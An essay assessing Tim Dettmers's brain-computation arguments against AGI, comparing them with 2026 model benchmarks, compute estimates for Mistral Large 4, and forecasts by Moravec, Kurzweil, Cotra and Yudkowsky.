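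Dettmers's argument about names is still a good one. He described Genie, a girl who grew up in extreme isolation and never mastered a language. By his account, she could make strangers understand what she wanted without words. An image classifier would beat her on any set of labelled photographs, but he thought it would be unfair to call the classifier better at recognising objects. The same caution applies to benchmark scores from 2026.

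Dettmers went further in a reply to a reader, arguing that hardware partly determines behaviour and that current hardware produces "stupid but fast behavior" such as looking something up in a table or multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). He contrasted this with picking something up, learning a language and seeing objects in the world. He expected his post's predictions to be quite correct if engineers stuck with that hardware.

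AI chips are still built mainly to multiply matrices, and AI systems have used that operation to learn dozens of languages and describe what is in a photograph. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes using 32 AI chips, and later 96, to develop a model that finds and repairs software faults by itself. Picking things up has been much harder. In his December 2025 essay, Dettmers points out that data from the physical world is expensive to collect and that no robot can reliably stitch a sleeve to a T-shirt. So he was wrong about two of his three examples but has a reasonable case on picking things up.

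### One design instead of ten thousand

In the 2015 post, Dettmers also asked whether anyone could match the brain's processing with "a simple general architecture". The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and its circuits seem carefully designed for particular functions. Some of those circuits have survived in species whose last common ancestor lived hundreds of millions of years ago. Dettmers thought that to build the equivalent in deep learning, engineers would have to meticulously combine 10,000 different convolutional architectures, each with its own activation functions.

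The transformer, a stack of nearly identical layers, came two years later. The first part of each layer, called attention, brings information into each piece of the input from other pieces. The second part, a small network, then processes each piece separately. Developers use this design for prose, computer code, images and sound with fairly little change.

In the December 2025 essay, Dettmers calls the transformer "close to physically optimal" because it combines the simplest ways of doing the two things that useful computation requires. This does not directly contradict his 2015 post, since he was writing about efficiency and did not say that transformers match the brain. But a reader of that post would not have expected one simple design to get this far, or Dettmers to think that it had little room for improvement.

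Specialised parts may be necessary for intelligence, but engineers do not have to design each one. Dettmers had imagined them fitting a different design to each function, as he thought evolution had done. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few at a time. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each step uses four of its 128 experts, plus one that is always active. One could argue that these experts are the 10,000 designs in another form, but the experts in such a model normally all have the same design, and training divides the work between them.

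Dettmers correctly predicted in 2020 that mixtures of experts would be useful, and he expected them to improve efficiency by one or two orders of magnitude. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its parameters for each token, about a twentieth of the total, so it needs roughly a twentieth of the computation of a model the same size that uses all of them. That is a gain of 1.3 orders of magnitude, although a model that used all its parameters would probably perform somewhat better.

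Designs that stayed closer to the brain had made less progress by 2021. *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* mentions a model of the visual system by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, which learned from about 1,000 eight-frame films of objects from 100 categories. Training took about 24 hours on 512 linked processor nodes. ImageNet, by comparison, has 14 million images in 20,000 categories. The comparison is unfair to brain-like models because far fewer engineers work on them, and Byrnes no longer endorses many details of the passage containing this example. Still, the example doesn't support the idea that following the brain more closely reduces the computing needed.

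### How much computation a current model uses

Dettmers thought it would be "rather naïve" to expect general intelligence from much less computation than the brain uses, even if engineers understood every detail of how the brain works. Nobody can test this directly until someone builds a general intelligence, but researchers can work out how much computation today's models use for the things they already do.

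Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its maker publishes its size, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not do for their leading models. Gerke, in *Large 4*, gave 49 billion active parameters for the preview of early October, while Mistral gives 52 billion for the version it released. The difference hardly affects the result. For each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word on average, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter:

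52 × 10^9 parameters × 2 operations ≈ 10^11 operations per token

10^11 operations × 100 tokens per second ≈ 10^13 operations per second

The assumed speed of 100 tokens a second is generous, since people speak at three or four. The result is about 100 million times smaller than Dettmers's lower bound for the brain, 1.075 × 10^21, and about a hundredth of the 10^15 that Carlsmith, in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, thought more likely than not to be enough.

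The calculation leaves out most of the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text. But the hardware limits the model's total computation, including attention. According to news.at, all the examples in Mistral's documentation run the model on eight graphics processors. Eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are among the fastest available, peak at about 2 × 10^16 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 1/50,000 of Dettmers's figure, and such a machine normally serves many people at once.

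Training may be the fairer comparison, because it takes far more computation than running the finished model and a brain has to learn as well as act. Gerke reports that Mistral used 3,800 Blackwell chips, which together peak at a little under 10^19 operations a second. Running at full speed for 100 days, they would have done about 8 × 10^25 operations. A brain does that many in 21 hours on Dettmers's estimate.

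None of this shows that 10^13 operations a second is enough for human-level AI. Mistral Large 4 does not control a body, and its weights stay fixed while it works, so it cannot learn a trade over several years as an apprentice does. Gerke notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are much better at programming, and they may use much more computation. But a model that used a hundred times as much as Mistral Large 4 would still use only a millionth of 10^21 operations a second.

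The amount of computation needed also depends heavily on the task. In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, a reader suggested that evolution has fitted people for social life, so a machine would probably need more computation to match them at socialising than at solving integrals. If so, a model that writes good software may have matched people only at a task that needs relatively little computation.

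Defending 10^21 on these grounds requires claiming that the abilities Mistral Large 4 lacks take about 100 million times as much computation as the ones it has. Dettmers's post offers a possible reason. He attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and robots are further behind than language models. But if movement accounts for nearly all of the computation, a machine that does only intellectual work could do without nearly all of it, and the estimate would be no reason to expect human-level AI of that kind to arrive later. Dettmers's formula gives 2.7 × 10^20 for the cerebrum alone, which is still more than ten million times as much as the model uses.

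He claimed that it is naive to expect general intelligence from much less computation than the brain uses. As he worded it, that claim is unresolved, but it was a bad guide to what AI could do with far less computation than he attributed to the brain.

### How near human-level AI is

The case that human-level AI is close rests mostly on how fast measured AI performance has improved. The research group METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026 it had reached at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent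 models by up to 20%.

In 2020 Tim Dettmers wrote that "our models will not improve much further". He allowed for about two more orders of magnitude of capability, not counting gains from better-designed networks, but did not say how capability should be measured. On METR's measure, models have improved from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in the three years since 2023. That is about 270-fold, or more than two orders of magnitude, so his prediction that models would not improve much has failed.

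Scores on two other benchmarks rose even faster. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, and the gap between the two shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model.

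The best score on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and later solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

Forecasters who study the question systematically are more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in the spring of 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of past forecasts) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile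 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Errors are a good reason for caution. METR's 16 hours is the task length at which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that the underlying technology is unreliable and always has been. He told the New York Times much the same in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT came out.

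The evidence shows both rapid gains and errors, and it does not settle whether human-level AI is three years away or twenty-five. That uncertainty matters less for the forecasts in the first table. Even if the experts' median of 2050 is right, Dettmers's earliest date of about 2115 is 65 years too late.

### Silly mistakes and other definitions

Whether Dettmers's claim that AGI is impossible on classical computers has held up depends on what he meant by AGI. In 2020 he defined it as human-level intelligence that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds reasonably, as a competent human does. By that standard nobody has built AGI, because models that can prove new theorems still sometimes invent a reference or misread a simple instruction.

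Dettmers had called AGI "impossible" under a stricter definition. He said he would be "pretty much in line" with Ethan, a participant in the discussion who thought AGI was coming, if the definition allowed "stupid mistakes" and required only that a system solve problems better than people on average. AI already meets this looser standard in competition mathematics and many kinds of written examination, though nobody has shown that it does so across the whole range of problems people solve at work.

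He had also written that computers might exploit physical dimensions that limit brains, and that the result would be "maybe superior in many aspects, but not AGI in the general sense". That is a fair description of the leading models of 2026, and better than many people managed in 2020. He was less perceptive about language, suggesting that quantum computers might at least give us excellent language processing if they fell short of AGI. Classical computers had achieved that by 2023.

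The requirement about silly mistakes has little to do with neurons. Nothing about dendrites implies that a classical computer must make such mistakes, and a faster computer does not always fix them. For example, Dettmers studied a small model that could repair almost none of the faults in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. The model would copy a function's name slightly wrong, fail to find the function, and try something else. He added a program that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, and the score rose from 0% to 7%. Making sure the model always finished its commands properly raised it to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

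The standard is also hard to apply because competent people make silly mistakes too, such as sending emails without the attachment or adding up columns wrongly. A machine's errors seem sillier partly because they occur where a person would not go wrong. To make the forecast testable, Dettmers would have to say how many such errors are too many.

In his 2025 essay, Dettmers added that true AGI must also do physical work, which he said makes up the largest sector of the economy. This sets a harder target, and most people in the field would say that no current system comes close to it. The definition is legitimate, but it makes the forecast mainly about robots. A month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text, and that people who did not learn to use them would be left behind. He gave up on automating his own email after more than 100 hours because doing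 it by hand was faster. Because his definition of AGI includes physical work, he can consistently believe that AI can take over much of an office worker's writing and that AGI will never happen.

### Forecasts that assumed simpler neurons

Forecasts that used the same method but assumed simpler neurons can help show whether assuming complex neurons caused the errors. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote the most important of these besides Moravec's and Kurzweil's, a report that became known as "biological anchors". Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

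| Forecast | Brain compute estimate | Date | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998: cheap hardware | 10^14 | 2020s | Roughly right |
| Moravec, 1998: machines start to rival human intelligence | 10^14 | By 2050 | Unresolved, but plausible |
| Kurzweil, 2001: hardware for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a machine passes a Turing test | 10^16 | By 2029 | Unresolved, but close |
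| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI | About 10^15 | Even chance by about 2050 | Unresolved; she later moved it to about 2040 |

In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,200 that performs roughly 10^14 16-bit operations a second, the speed Moravec had specified. Kurzweil's figure was 200 times higher, so the $1,000 computer he had forecast for 2023 did not arrive that year.

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029 looks much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Kurzweil's own version, on which he made a public bet in 2002, involves hours of questioning by each judge, and nobody has yet run it successfully.

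Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra also estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized network, starting from an estimate close to Carlsmith's for running one. Her training estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, the amount a human brain performs while a person grows up, to about 10^41, the amount performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She weighted these estimates, added assumptions about prices, spending and better algorithms, and got an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

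In August 2022 she moved that date to about 2040. Her reasons included a lower bar, since AI that could automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and the continued improvement of larger networks with no major setbacks. None of her reasons involved new findings about neurons. Developers have trained several models with more than 10^24 operations, enough to test the low end of her range, and none is human-level. A forecast that assumed simple neurons and little training would therefore have given too early a date.

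### Yudkowsky's objection to all brain-based dates

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that the whole method was unsound. His first example was Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which he read as forecasting human-level AI around 2010. He thought Cotra's report repeated the mistake in a more elaborate form.

He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is available computing power, which one can extrapolate from a graph. The second is how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge, which we know almost nothing about. The requirement falls as engineers learn more, so there is no fixed amount of computing power that hardware must reach. Even a perfect measurement of the brain's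 operations would give the requirement at only one level of knowledge, and nobody knows how it changes across the others.

Yudkowsky was nevertheless confident that AI could need fewer operations than the brain. Even a fast neuron fires only about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel many things that a chip could do one after another. One fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones running in parallel, but the reverse is often impossible because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Neurons are also noisy, which makes exact arithmetic inefficient for them. He imagined an opponent asking whether general intelligence might require simulating the brain down to its signalling molecules, a stronger version of Dettmers's premise, and found the idea so implausible that he hardly thought it worth refuting.

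Published estimates of the brain's computing power also support Yudkowsky. AI Impacts (2015) found that they range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, or about 53 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, the choice of estimate alone can move a forecast by more than a century. Some of that spread exists because people were estimating different things. The researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 falls within their range, but he used it to forecast when AI would arrive.

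Dettmers's forecast went wrong mostly because of his estimate of the complexity of neurons, together with the slow hardware growth he assumed. With Carlsmith's estimate in place of his own, his method puts the necessary hardware in 2017 or 2018, whichever growth rate one uses. That would also have been a poor forecast of AI, since human-level AI had not arrived nine years later. A better estimate of what neurons do would have corrected the hardware date but would not have addressed the software, which is the other half of the problem.

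The record since 2018 is more favorable to forecasting from the brain's computing power than Yudkowsky's assessment was. Moravec believed that AI would progress rapidly once cheap machines approached the power of a brain. It did so in the 2020s, about when he expected to have such machines, although he could not have described a transformer. He may have been lucky, since he had earlier given other estimates and dates. But another plausible explanation is that researchers discover what large networks can do only when they can afford to train them. If so, an estimate of the brain's computing power can indicate roughly when those experiments become possible, provided the estimate is not a million times too high.
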